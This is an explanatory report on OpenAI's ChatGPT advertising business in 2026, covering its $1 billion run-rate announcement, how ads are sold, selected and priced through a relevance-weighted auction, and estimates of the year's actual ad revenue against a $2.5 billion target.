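# ChatGPT advertising as OpenAI's fourth source of revenue before a possible 2027 IPO

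## What OpenAI announced in August 2026 and the terms needed to judge it

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that more than a billion people use every week. Until 2026 it earned its money from individuals, employers and software developers who paid to use its models. In February 2026 it also began to sell advertising, which appears with ChatGPT's answers for people on the free version and the cheapest subscription.

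On August 31, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT ads had reached an annualized revenue run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. Tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform, and ads were available in over 40 countries. Starting later that day, businesses across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa could buy ads through Ads Manager, a self-service tool that OpenAI had introduced in May. OpenAI said that small and medium-sized businesses made up "a material share" of the ad business and that advertisers outside the United States made up a growing share, but it gave no figure for either.

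OpenAI also described advertising as "one pillar of OpenAI's diversified business model" and named three others: consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs. Counting that list makes advertising the fourth source of revenue, though OpenAI did not call it that, and other sources divide the business differently. 李, in *ChatGPT广告业务年化营收破10亿美元，OpenAI再添变现引擎*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, described ads as the third way OpenAI makes money at scale, after subscriptions and the API. In January, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put consumer and team subscriptions together, treated the API as a separate business, and grouped advertising with commerce, meaning purchases that begin in ChatGPT.

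### What each revenue line sells

Consumer subscriptions give individuals fuller access to ChatGPT for a monthly fee. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the Plus plan cost $20 and the Pro plan $200; Go, the cheapest plan, started in the US at $8. OpenAI (2026) reported over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users when it closed a funding round on March 31, so roughly one user in eighteen was paying.

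Enterprise offerings are ChatGPT accounts and related tools that organizations buy for their staff, for a subscription fee plus charges that rise with use. The API (application programming interface) lets developers and companies run OpenAI's models inside their own software, and they pay by usage. Advertising sells businesses a chance to appear to people on the Free and Go tiers who are asking ChatGPT about something relevant.

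These revenue lines overlap. A Go subscriber brings in money on two of them by paying a fee and seeing ads. A large company may buy both staff accounts and API usage, and in March OpenAI discussed its API traffic as part of the enterprise business, which it put at more than 40% of revenue. Advertising differs from the other three lines because the advertiser pays, rather than the user or the user's employer, and the advertiser and the user may want different things from the same answer.

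### Run rate, revenue, listing and valuation

An annualized run rate scales the revenue of a recent period up to twelve months, for example by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. A run rate of $1 billion corresponds to about $83 million a month, or $2.7 million a day. Channel Insider's *ChatGPT Ads Reach $1 Billion as OpenAI Expands Self-Service Access* explained the August figure as monthly ad revenue extrapolated over a year, not money already collected. OpenAI did not state which period it had used. When a business is growing fast, the latest week will usually give a higher run rate than the latest quarter.

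Recognized revenue is what a company books for a period under accounting rules, and it appears in audited accounts. Suppose a business earns $1 million in January, its first month, and $2 million in February. At the end of February, its recognized revenue for the year so far is $3 million, and its run rate is $24 million, which is February's revenue multiplied by 12. Both numbers are correct, but the run rate is a good estimate of a year's revenue only if monthly revenue stays near February's level.

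The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets. According to its *Updated Investor Bulletin*, an initial public offering (IPO) has historically meant a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The company must normally register that sale beforehand, typically on Form S-1. An S-1 must contain financial statements in a prescribed form, and the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* adds that the company must supply any other information needed to keep its disclosures from being misleading. A blog post about a milestone has no prescribed contents. OpenAI submitted its S-1 confidentially in June 2026, as companies can at first, so outsiders who read the August post had no public filing to compare it with.

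A company's valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for a part of it. The widely quoted $852 billion comes from OpenAI's March funding round and is "post-money", meaning it includes the $122 billion investors had just committed. Without that money, the valuation was $730 billion. The $852 billion figure is also out of date. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a November round at a valuation almost 50% higher.

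### From "last resort" to pillar

Two years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken against advertising in a talk with the venture capitalist Patrick Chung at Harvard's Memorial Church. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) quotes him most fully: "I will disclose, just as a personal bias, that I hate ads." Altman granted that ads had given the early internet a way to pay for itself, but thought that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. He called the mixture of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said advertising would be a "last resort".

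The talk took place on May 1, 2024, according to Harvard Magazine (2024), which reported on it at the time, and the description of the recording in Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*. Tubefilter mistakenly places it in October 2024. Altman made another much-quoted remark, that he hated ads "as an aesthetic choice", on a different occasion, according to The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026).

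Altman called ads a last resort but never ruled them out. eWeek's *OpenAI's CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It 'Last Resort'* (2024) reported that by December 2024 Friar was leaving the possibility open while saying that OpenAI had no active plans. Altman's language then softened. Search Engine Land quoted his 2024 remarks alongside a later one, that there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be a net win for the user, though he did not yet know what it was. In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded in October 2025, Altman said he expected OpenAI to try ads at some point and added, "I do not think it is our biggest revenue opportunity," as The Keyword's *Sam Altman signals possible ads on ChatGPT* reported.

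On January 16, 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced the plan in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI would test ads in the US on the Free and Go tiers and keep more expensive plans ad-free. Simo said the purpose was to widen access, so that people could use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. Several of the promises almost directly address Altman's old complaint about incentives. Ads would not influence answers, OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers, and it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Simo also wrote that the long-term focus remained on products "valuable enough to pay for", with ads playing "a part" in a diverse revenue model, a more modest role than a pillar. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) reports Friar's remarks five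 days later at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She argued that OpenAI's mission was to benefit all of humanity and not only "humanity who can pay", and that this required a strong business model.

The US test began on February 9 and included only logged-in adults. Free users could turn off the ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. Anthropic, which develops the rival Claude models, promised to stay free of ads and ran a Super Bowl commercial that appeared to mock OpenAI's decision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos that the move felt early. Axios reported both reactions in *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

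OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records the expansion. On March 26, OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and reported that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. By the end of that month, it said ad sales had reached an annualized pace above $100 million. On May 7, it named the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea as the next markets, and on August 11 it confirmed ads had launched in all five.

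August 31 was the 203rd day after the test began, so if OpenAI counted from February 9, ads had crossed the $1 billion rate by August 27 at the latest. The log lists only nine countries up to August 11, so the other thirty or more in the August 31 announcement were probably recent additions that had contributed little to the $1 billion pace. That is mildly encouraging for OpenAI, since they make up most of the countries on its list.

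### What OpenAI wrote and what reporters added

The August post does not mention an IPO, investors or a valuation. Reporters added all three, with some reason. As early as January 16, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the ad plan as part of an effort to diversify revenue before a potential listing. In August the link became the main story. Drawing on a CNBC report, Lee (2026), in *OpenAI, eyeing IPO, sees ad revenue surge to $1 billion annualized*, presented advertising as a new core revenue stream for a company preparing to go public.

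*OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026), from the technology news site SiliconANGLE, said OpenAI was under growing pressure to justify its $852 billion valuation before its IPO. It cited second-quarter sales of $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter, and an operating loss of $12.3 billion. Anthropic had just reported sales of $11.6 billion and a small profit for the same quarter. The article also noted that ads still brought in only a small part of OpenAI's revenue.

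It is fair to infer from the numbers that the pressure existed, but the claim that OpenAI published the milestone to relieve it is a plausible guess, with no direct evidence in the post. SiliconANGLE also attributes to OpenAI two figures that are not in the August 31 text: a 2026 goal of $2.5 billion from ads, and total annualized revenue on course to pass $40 billion. It changes "more than 50 technology and measurement partners" to partnerships with more than 50 brands. Someone who read only the press coverage could easily mistake the revenue figures for part of the announcement.

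OpenAI told investors in April to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Daily Upside observed that OpenAI was celebrating a $1 billion run rate in a year for which it had forecast $2.5 billion. *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, was more favorable, emphasizing the tenfold rise since March and judging the 2026 target within closer reach. Days before the announcement, agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

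The expected listing date has also changed since the August reports. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, reported the confidential filing on June 8, and at the end of August SiliconANGLE wrote that the IPO "could launch later this year". Altman then said it would not happen in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* mentioned his statement in September and reported talks on a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. By November, Deutscher expected the IPO sometime in 2027.

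### The questions the claim leaves open

The August post gives little evidence for judging whether OpenAI relies on advertising enough to call it a pillar. Ad revenue was running at a $1 billion pace in late August, but the total booked since February could be far smaller. The post also omits OpenAI's total revenue and the revenue from the other three lines, so readers can't calculate advertising's share.

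The April presentations that Axios described projected ad revenue of $100 billion by 2030, a hundred times the August pace. Seven months of sales from a very low base are weak evidence for a growth forecast that runs to 2030.

The ads might weaken users' trust in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in August that its measures of trust and relevance "have remained strong", but it did not publish them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) that users cannot check whether a commercial interest has shaped an answer. Altman voiced a similar worry at Harvard. If some users come to suspect this, OpenAI could also lose revenue from subscriptions, which bring in much more money than ads.

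The value of the ad business to someone buying the shares depends on the profit left after the cost of serving free users, which OpenAI has not disclosed for ads, and on how much of the hoped-for growth is already in the share price. Investors had seen the $100 billion forecast months before OpenAI announced its first $1 billion.

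## How ChatGPT ads are sold, selected and charged for

OpenAI earns a few cents or a few dollars when someone sees an ad or clicks on it. To advertise a family tent, a small camping shop would open an account in Ads Manager, enter a credit card and wait for OpenAI to check the business. It would then set a budget and a maximum bid, upload its ad, and write "context hints", which describe the conversations where a tent might be relevant, such as planning a first camping trip with children. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, these hints guide the matching but are not exact-match keywords. The shop can't buy the word "tent" as it could on a search engine.

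Before the ad can run, OpenAI's automated systems review its text, image and landing page (the page a click leads to). They send some cases to human reviewers, depending on the risk and the system's confidence, according to OpenAI's *Ad policies*.

### Who can see the ad, and where

Ads appear only on the Free and Go tiers, but they are no longer limited to logged-in adults, as they were at launch. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported that OpenAI initially showed no ads to logged-out users, right after ChatGPT had generated an image, or in Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory of the user. Logged-out users began seeing ads on April 23, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising. Since October, OpenAI has also been testing ads with several images that appear while ChatGPT is generating a picture and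 vanish when it is ready. Temporary Chats remain free of ads.

OpenAI does not show ads to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18. According to its help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, it relies on the user's stated age and on a model that predicts age from signals such as times of use and topics of conversation. Logged-out visitors have no account to check, so some minors presumably see ads, but OpenAI shows these visitors only ads suitable for all audiences.

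Free users who turn ads off get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, do not have this option. To avoid ads, they must upgrade to Plus or Pro, or go back to the Free tier and accept its tighter limits.

The ad is a small labeled card below ChatGPT's answer, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. PPC Land reported in May that OpenAI recommended about 16 characters for the headline. The format has since expanded. Modern Retail's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* (2026) described a version in August that shows several products from one advertiser, and MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reported a test that puts several advertisers into one placement.

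OpenAI's policies, last updated on November 20, bar ads from conversations about personal health, mental distress, political advocacy, weapons and gambling, and from those that show signs of personal vulnerability such as grief, loneliness or unstable housing. A passing mention does not necessarily rule out ads, because OpenAI looks at whether the subject is central and whether the user has disclosed something sensitive. For example, OpenAI can show a tent ad to someone comparing tents for a holiday, but should not show it to someone who needs a tent because they have lost their home.

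The policies also exclude some advertisers altogether, including sellers of alcohol and tobacco, gambling companies, dating apps, political campaigns and government bodies. Health and financial advertisers need OpenAI's approval and, with few exceptions, must be in the US. The rules have loosened since the summer, when Search Engine Journal found that OpenAI still banned ads for legal advice. The November policies let licensed US lawyers advertise, including for personal injury and immigration work.

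### How OpenAI selects an ad

Suppose a user on the Free tier asks which tent would suit two adults and three children in a wet climate. OpenAI described in October how ads are then chosen, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the steps. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find possible ads. A language model that OpenAI has trained for the task processes the conversation and proposes candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that this model infers intent over several turns, so a budget mentioned three messages earlier can still affect which ads it proposes.

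Further checks cover each candidate ad's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Filters remove duplicates and ads that fail targeting or policy rules, and they keep campaigns within their budgets. An auction then sets the placement and price. After the auction, OpenAI may still suppress an ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late, and a separate model writes a neutral introduction for the ads that remain. This whole process runs separately from the system that writes the answer, so a slow ad does not delay the reply.

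The signals always include the current conversation, the ad's text, its landing page, the advertiser's hints, and general information such as the user's rough location and language. If the user has left personalization on, OpenAI can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory and the user's earlier reactions to ads. A user who discussed camping last week and asks about school holidays today might then see an ad for a tent. If the user turns personalization off, ChatGPT still shows ads but OpenAI doesn't use those extra signals to select them. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so it has to select ads there based on the current chat.

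OpenAI has changed its description of how it ranks ads since February. The launch post said that if several advertisers were competing, OpenAI would "select the one that is most relevant to your chat" to show first. The Danish edition, *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), still includes that sentence. In May, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), an academic paper, still summarized OpenAI's documentation as selecting ads "based primarily on relevance". The help pages now refer to "expected relevance and outcomes" and list advertisers' bids among the ranking factors. Bids may have mattered less at first, when OpenAI charged a standard price, but the later wording is the more accurate guide to why one advertiser's ad is chosen over another's.

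### An auction that the highest bidder can lose

In late October, OpenAI's help page for advertisers described the method as "a relevance-weighted, second-price auction". By mid-November, OpenAI had removed that sentence and the next one, which said the system aims to maximize value for both advertisers and users. The removal does not show that the auction has changed, and the description remains the best available.

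"Second-price" means the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The Keyword's *ChatGPT ads pricing* gives the simplest case, in which an advertiser with a $5 maximum bid beats a rival bidding $3.20 and pays just above $3.20. "Relevance-weighted" means OpenAI adjusts each bid for how well the ad fits the conversation before comparing bids.

OpenAI has not published its scoring formula, so the table below uses an illustrative one, which multiplies each advertiser's maximum bid by the clicks expected per thousand times ChatGPT shows the ad. Expected clicks are only a rough stand-in for relevance, which OpenAI assesses separately.

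| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Expected clicks per 1,000 showings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camping shop (family tent) | $3 | 9 | 27 |
| Outdoor clothing brand | $4 | 6 | 24 |
| Holiday booking site | $5 | 4 | 20 |

The camping shop wins even though it bid the least, and the booking site bid the most but comes last. To stay ahead of the clothing brand's score of 24, the shop needs to pay 24 divided by its nine expected clicks, or about $2.67 a click. If a better ad raised its expected clicks to ten, the price would fall to $2.40.

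Weighting by relevance can also earn OpenAI more. If only the bids counted, the booking site would win and pay the second-highest bid, $4 a click, which at four clicks per thousand showings would bring in $16. The camping shop's nine clicks at $2.67 bring in $24. In this example, the user sees a more useful ad and OpenAI makes more money, which is the argument for this kind of auction. However, an ad can also attract clicks without being much use to the people who click on it.

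### From $60 per thousand showings to bidding for sales

The camping shop could not have bought ads in February, when OpenAI sold the first ones directly to large companies by CPM, the price of a thousand showings. PPC Land reported a CPM of $60, compared with often under $20 at Meta, and a minimum spend of $250,000. In April, OpenAI cut the minimum to $50,000, gave some advertisers early access to Ads Manager, and was reportedly selling at CPMs as low as $25. A price cut of more than half within ten weeks suggests that advertisers did not think a thousand showings were worth $60 once the novelty had passed, although OpenAI was also adding ad space at the time.

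On May 5, OpenAI announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that it was gradually opening Ads Manager to US businesses and letting advertisers pay per click (CPC) as an alternative to paying per thousand showings (CPM). It also removed the minimum spend, according to The Keyword's *ChatGPT ads*. OpenAI suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click, which would equal a CPM of $30 to $50 if 1% of showings led to a click. *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S* (Southern, 2026) reported panel data in September that put the US click rate below 1%, so a thousand US showings at those prices would earn OpenAI less than $30 to $50.

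Over the summer, OpenAI added bidding for conversions, which are actions the advertiser wants after the click, such as purchases or sign-ups. In September, OpenAI's *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, a guide for developers, told advertisers to state how much a conversion was worth to them. OpenAI would still charge by the click, so the advertiser would bear the loss if OpenAI overestimated how many clicks would lead to conversions. Suppose the camping shop is willing to pay $60 for each tent sold. If OpenAI predicts that 5% of clicks will lead to a sale, that supports a bid of $3 a click. If only 2.5% do, the shop still pays $2.67 a click, or about $107 per sale.

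By the end of August, OpenAI said that most campaigns used CPC or outcome-optimized bidding. That is a count of campaigns, so a few large brands buying by CPM could still account for much of the spending.

In October, OpenAI began to let advertisers who bid for conversions pay each time their ad is shown. OpenAI's help page *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* recommends this option, saying that "Selecting Clicks will lower your conversions". OpenAI reasons that people may see an ad and buy later without clicking. That is plausible, but under this option OpenAI also gets paid when nobody clicks.

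According to The Keyword, OpenAI was piloting a fourth method with selected advertisers, in which they pay only for completed actions. In May, Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reported that OpenAI had promised this method. According to the October help page, advertisers bidding for conversions would still not pay per conversion.

The next table compares the bills for 10,000 showings of a useless ad, using illustrative prices of $25 per thousand showings and $4 per click.

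| Way of buying | Nobody clicks | 50 people click, nobody buys |
|---|---|---|
| CPM | $250 | $250 |
| CPC | $0 | $200 |
| Bidding for conversions, billed by click | $0 | $200 |
| Bidding for conversions, billed by showing | $250 | $250 |
| Paying per action (pilot) | $0 | $0 |

Under CPM, the advertiser bears the whole risk that an ad fails. Under CPC, OpenAI earns nothing for the space if an ad attracts no clicks, but the advertiser still bears the risk that clicks don't lead to sales. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) described campaigns in August that drew clicks at a reasonable rate but had problems after the click. OpenAI would bear the risk of a failed sale only if advertisers paid per action.

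OpenAI has also taken over more of the bidding. Under its *Maximize Results Bid Strategy*, the default for eligible new ad groups, OpenAI's software sets bids to get as many clicks or conversions as the budget allows, but doesn't guarantee the cost of either. Advertisers can switch back to manual bids if they don't want the seller of the ad space to decide how much they offer for it.

### How an advertiser finds out whether the ad worked

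The camping shop can see in Ads Manager how often ChatGPT showed its ad, how many people clicked, and what it spent. Those figures don't include tent sales, which the shop can track with two OpenAI tools. The pixel is a piece of code on the shop's website that sends OpenAI a message when a visitor does something the shop has chosen to track. i-SCOOP's *How ChatGPT decides which ads you see* lists examples of these actions, including viewing a page, placing an order, becoming a sales lead, and starting a trial or subscription. The Conversions API lets the shop send records of these actions from its own systems. OpenAI describes it as more reliable than the pixel alone.

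Each tool has to link a purchase on one site to an ad on another. For *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, Buchodi captured traffic from consenting participants' phones and found that every ad carried four encrypted tokens for this purpose. Tracking code on the merchant's site reported product views to OpenAI.

OpenAI receives more detailed information than advertisers do. Advertisers receive totals and, according to OpenAI, never a user's chats, name, email or IP address. OpenAI receives reports of individual purchases and other actions, which it can use to choose future ads. PPC Land noted that, since April 30, OpenAI's US privacy policy has disclosed that advertisers send the company data on purchases and that it shares information about users with other marketing firms to help target ads.

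Measurement matters to OpenAI because most advertisers can move their money elsewhere the following month. If the shop spends $320 on 80 clicks and sells four tents, each sale has cost $80. It will probably renew if it makes $100 on a tent and stop if it makes $60, but without conversion tracking it would not know how many sales came from the ads. Buyers had no such tracking until the spring, and PPC Land described them as "taking OpenAI's word for it". Meta and Google have had years to build tools and a track record for checking their numbers. Digiday argued that how quickly ChatGPT attracts performance budgets, the money advertisers spend to get measurable sales, would depend heavily on how soon the market had the same for OpenAI.

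Even accurate tracking can give an ad too much credit, because some of the four buyers might have bought a tent from the shop anyway. The problem is worse when OpenAI counts "view-through" conversions, in which the buyer saw the ad but did not click. A geographic experiment, in which the shop runs ads in some regions but not others and compares total sales, gives stronger evidence for setting future budgets than the conversions OpenAI attributes to its ads. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI was exploring such experiments in October with the measurement companies Haus, Measured and WorkMagic.

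### What makes ad revenue grow

Ad revenue is the number of people who can see ads, multiplied by the average number of ads each person sees and the average price per ad shown. OpenAI has been working on all three.

The number of people eligible to see ads has grown quickly. OpenAI added logged-out users in April and expanded from nine countries in mid-August to 89 by late October, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's total audience in October at 1.2 billion people a week, including subscribers who see no ads. Most further growth in the eligible audience will have to come from new users, since OpenAI has already opened many of the markets where it can sell ads.

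Far less is known about how many ads each person sees. In late March 2026, about 85% of users were eligible for ads and fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. The Next Web (2026) reported the second figure as fewer than a fifth of eligible users. OpenAI does not appear to have updated either number, but outside firms have since measured how often ads appear:

- Evertune's *How ChatGPT Ads Work*, from a company that sells marketing software, estimated in June that roughly 12% of ChatGPT responses contained an ad.
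- The search-marketing firm SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the US on July 23 and got ads on 12,974 of them, or 26%. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, noted that this was about as often as in Google's AI Mode.
- Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reported in September that ads were also becoming more common in retail conversations among US desktop users.

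These figures are shares of responses, prompts or conversations, so they aren't comparable with the March figure, which is a share of people. If 12% of responses carried an ad at random, someone who sent ten messages in a day would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one ad. In practice, ads cluster in conversations about shopping, which many people go days without having. The share of users who see an ad on a given day has probably risen since March, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

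OpenAI could raise ad revenue a great deal by showing more ads, as long as advertisers want the space and users put up with them. A $1 billion annual run rate is about $19 million a week. At the $25 CPM that buyers reported in April, OpenAI would earn that by showing about 770 million ads a week, fewer than one for each ChatGPT user. At $10, it would need to show 1.9 billion, or not quite two per user. The image-generation ads create new ad space, and Sponsored Agents may too. OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents in September, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. They let people chat with a business's AI agent after clicking an ad.

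Price depends mostly on competition. If a fourth advertiser with a score of 26 joined the auction for the tent conversation, the camping shop would still win but would pay $2.89 a click instead of $2.67. With no rivals, it would pay the minimum OpenAI had set. The growth from about 600 advertisers in March to tens of thousands in August therefore matters for price as well as volume. Some space still goes unsold. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had turned to two companies whose software advertisers already use to buy space across the web. Opening more countries and showing more ads will add little revenue where too few advertisers bid.

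## How to turn the run-rate figures into actual ad revenue

OpenAI has not said how much ad revenue it has booked since February. It has given run rates for four points in the year, which give a rough estimate of $0.8 billion for 2026, about a third of the $2.5 billion it told investors to expect.

### The four figures

On March 26, an OpenAI spokesperson said the US ad pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, Reuters). The $1 billion announcement followed on August 31. In late September, David Dugan, who leads OpenAI's ad sales, was still citing a run rate above $1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*).

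Friar gave the other two figures together in early December. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the pace rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, November 30. EconoTimes did not name the event where Friar spoke, but it was probably the AI+SF Summit in San Francisco on December 3, since Axios (2026) listed her among the speakers.

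| When | Run rate | Who gave the figure | Period measured | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Over $100 million | OpenAI spokesperson | Not stated | $0.27 million |
| August 31 | $1 billion | OpenAI announcement | Not stated | $2.7 million |
| Before the holidays, no exact date | $2 billion | Friar, in December | Not stated | $5.5 million |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | Friar, in December | Probably Cyber Monday alone | $8.2 million |

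Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reported that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its company-wide run rate. Friar linked the jump from $2 billion to $3 billion with Cyber Monday, and if Friar spoke on December 3, only two full days had passed since then. The $3 billion figure is therefore almost certainly based on a very short period, most likely Cyber Monday itself.

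People sometimes mistake run rates for money already received. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) said in May that OpenAI had reportedly "banked over $100 million" from its pilot after six weeks. Even at a pace of $100 million a year from the first day, ads would have earned about $12 million in the 45 days to March 26. The true figure was probably half that or less, because sales started from almost nothing.

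### How much the measuring period matters

According to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*, a run rate isn't very helpful for companies whose revenue fluctuates during the year, such as sellers of seasonal products. Ad revenue also fluctuates, because those sellers buy more ads when their customers are shopping.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose OpenAI's ad sales grew by a constant percentage each day from the $1 billion pace on August 31 to the $2 billion pace on Thanksgiving, November 26, stayed level through Sunday, and jumped to the $3 billion pace for Cyber Monday only. That evening, OpenAI could truthfully have announced any of the run rates in this table.

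| Period scaled up to a year | Ad revenue in the period | Run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Monday | $8.2 million | $3.0 billion |
| The last seven days | $41 million | $2.1 billion |
| November | $154 million | $1.9 billion |
| September to November | $371 million | $1.5 billion |

The highest figure is twice the lowest, although all four describe the same sales. The three-month figure is low because it includes September, when the business was much smaller. The one-day figure is high because of the shopping holiday. The seven-day and one-month figures are the most useful for estimating ad revenue in early 2027, although a normal week in mid-November would be better.

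An established company avoids this problem by comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. OpenAI can't do that yet because it had no ads in 2025, and it won't be able to compare two Cyber Mondays until November 2027. A run rate based on January could also make the business look weaker than it is, because many advertisers cut spending after the holidays.

### An estimate of ad revenue in 2026

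Ad revenue for a period is the average run rate during that period, multiplied by the number of days and divided by 365. The average is hard to determine because it depends on how the run rate moved between announcements.

The annualized run rate rose from $100 million on March 26 to $1 billion on August 31, 158 days later. If it rose by the same number of dollars every day, it averaged the midpoint, $550 million, and OpenAI earned 158/365 of that, or about $238 million. If it grew by the same percentage every day, it was low for more of that time. Its average was then the $900 million increase divided by the natural logarithm of ten (because the run rate grew tenfold), or $391 million, and OpenAI earned about $169 million.

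Extending this to the whole year requires a few assumptions:

- Each run rate matches the actual daily pace on the date given for it.
- Ads started from zero on February 9 in the straight-line version and from a $10 million pace in the exponential one, since percentage growth can't start from zero.
- The business reached the $2 billion pace on Thanksgiving and stayed there until Cyber Monday.
- After Cyber Monday, it either fell straight back to $2 billion or stays at $3 billion until December 31.

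| Period | Straight-line growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 25 | $6 million | $5 million |
| March 26 to August 30 | $238 million | $169 million |
| August 31 to November 25 | $358 million | $344 million |
| November 26 to December 31, if the pace fell back | $200 million | $200 million |
| November 26 to December 31, if the pace holds | $285 million | $285 million |
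| **2026 total, if the pace fell back** | **$802 million** | **$718 million** |
| **2026 total, if the pace holds** | **$887 million** | **$803 million** |

The real path probably lies between the two columns. Between March and August, the run rate doubled about every 48 days, but the next doubling took about 87 days. Percentage growth slowed, while the daily increase in the run rate rose from about $6 million to about $11 million. If both changes were gradual, sales before August 31 at first grew more slowly than the straight-line version implies, but faster than the exponential version implies.

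The assumption about dates matters somewhat less than the growth path. If ads had reached the $2 billion pace by November 1 and then stayed level until Thanksgiving, the total would rise by $35–40 million. The period OpenAI used to measure its run rates could matter more. If it averaged the previous 30 days, the actual pace reached each level about two weeks before the average did, which could add around $80 million. If it chose its best days, the estimate is too high. Given these uncertainties, a reasonable range for 2026 ad revenue is $0.7 billion to $0.95 billion.

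Whichever version is right, at least 70% of the year's ad revenue comes after August 31. When OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate, it had probably booked between $174 million and $244 million from ads since launch.

The same calculation gives ad revenue of roughly $205 million to $240 million for the third quarter, July to September. Readers could eventually check this estimate if OpenAI files a public S-1 that reports advertising separately. If the reported figure is much lower, the August run rate probably came from an unusually good few days. A much higher figure would suggest that OpenAI based the run rate on a longer period, or that ad revenue grew faster in early summer than either version assumes.

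### Battelle's lower estimate

Two days after the August announcement, Battelle (2026) estimated in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that ads would bring in half a billion dollars in their first full year. Battelle based the figure on the $1 billion run rate but did not show the calculation. The estimate was cautious, because ads would have earned about $510 million by the end of December even if the run rate had grown exponentially until August 31 and then stayed flat. Friar's later figures imply that ad revenue passed half a billion dollars sometime in November.

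Battelle's comparison with older companies still holds, and the higher estimate favors OpenAI more. Adjusted for inflation, Google earned $169 million in the first year after it launched AdWords, its system for selling search ads, and Facebook earned $80 million in the first year of its News Feed ads. At $0.8 billion, OpenAI would have earned nearly five times as much as Google and ten times as much as Facebook, in slightly less than a year.

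However, OpenAI could sell to businesses that already had online ad budgets and people to manage them, while Google had to persuade businesses to advertise online at all. According to Battelle, companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets on digital advertising in 2001, compared with more than 70% now. The mature market probably helps explain the fast first year of ChatGPT advertising, but Battelle treats it as an obstacle to later growth because OpenAI will have to take much of its revenue from strong incumbents.

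### Did OpenAI meet its $2.5 billion target?

If the $2.5 billion target was for revenue during 2026, OpenAI will miss it by a wide margin. Ads would have had to bring in an average of about $7.7 million a day from February 9 to December 31, close to the $8.2 million implied for Cyber Monday.

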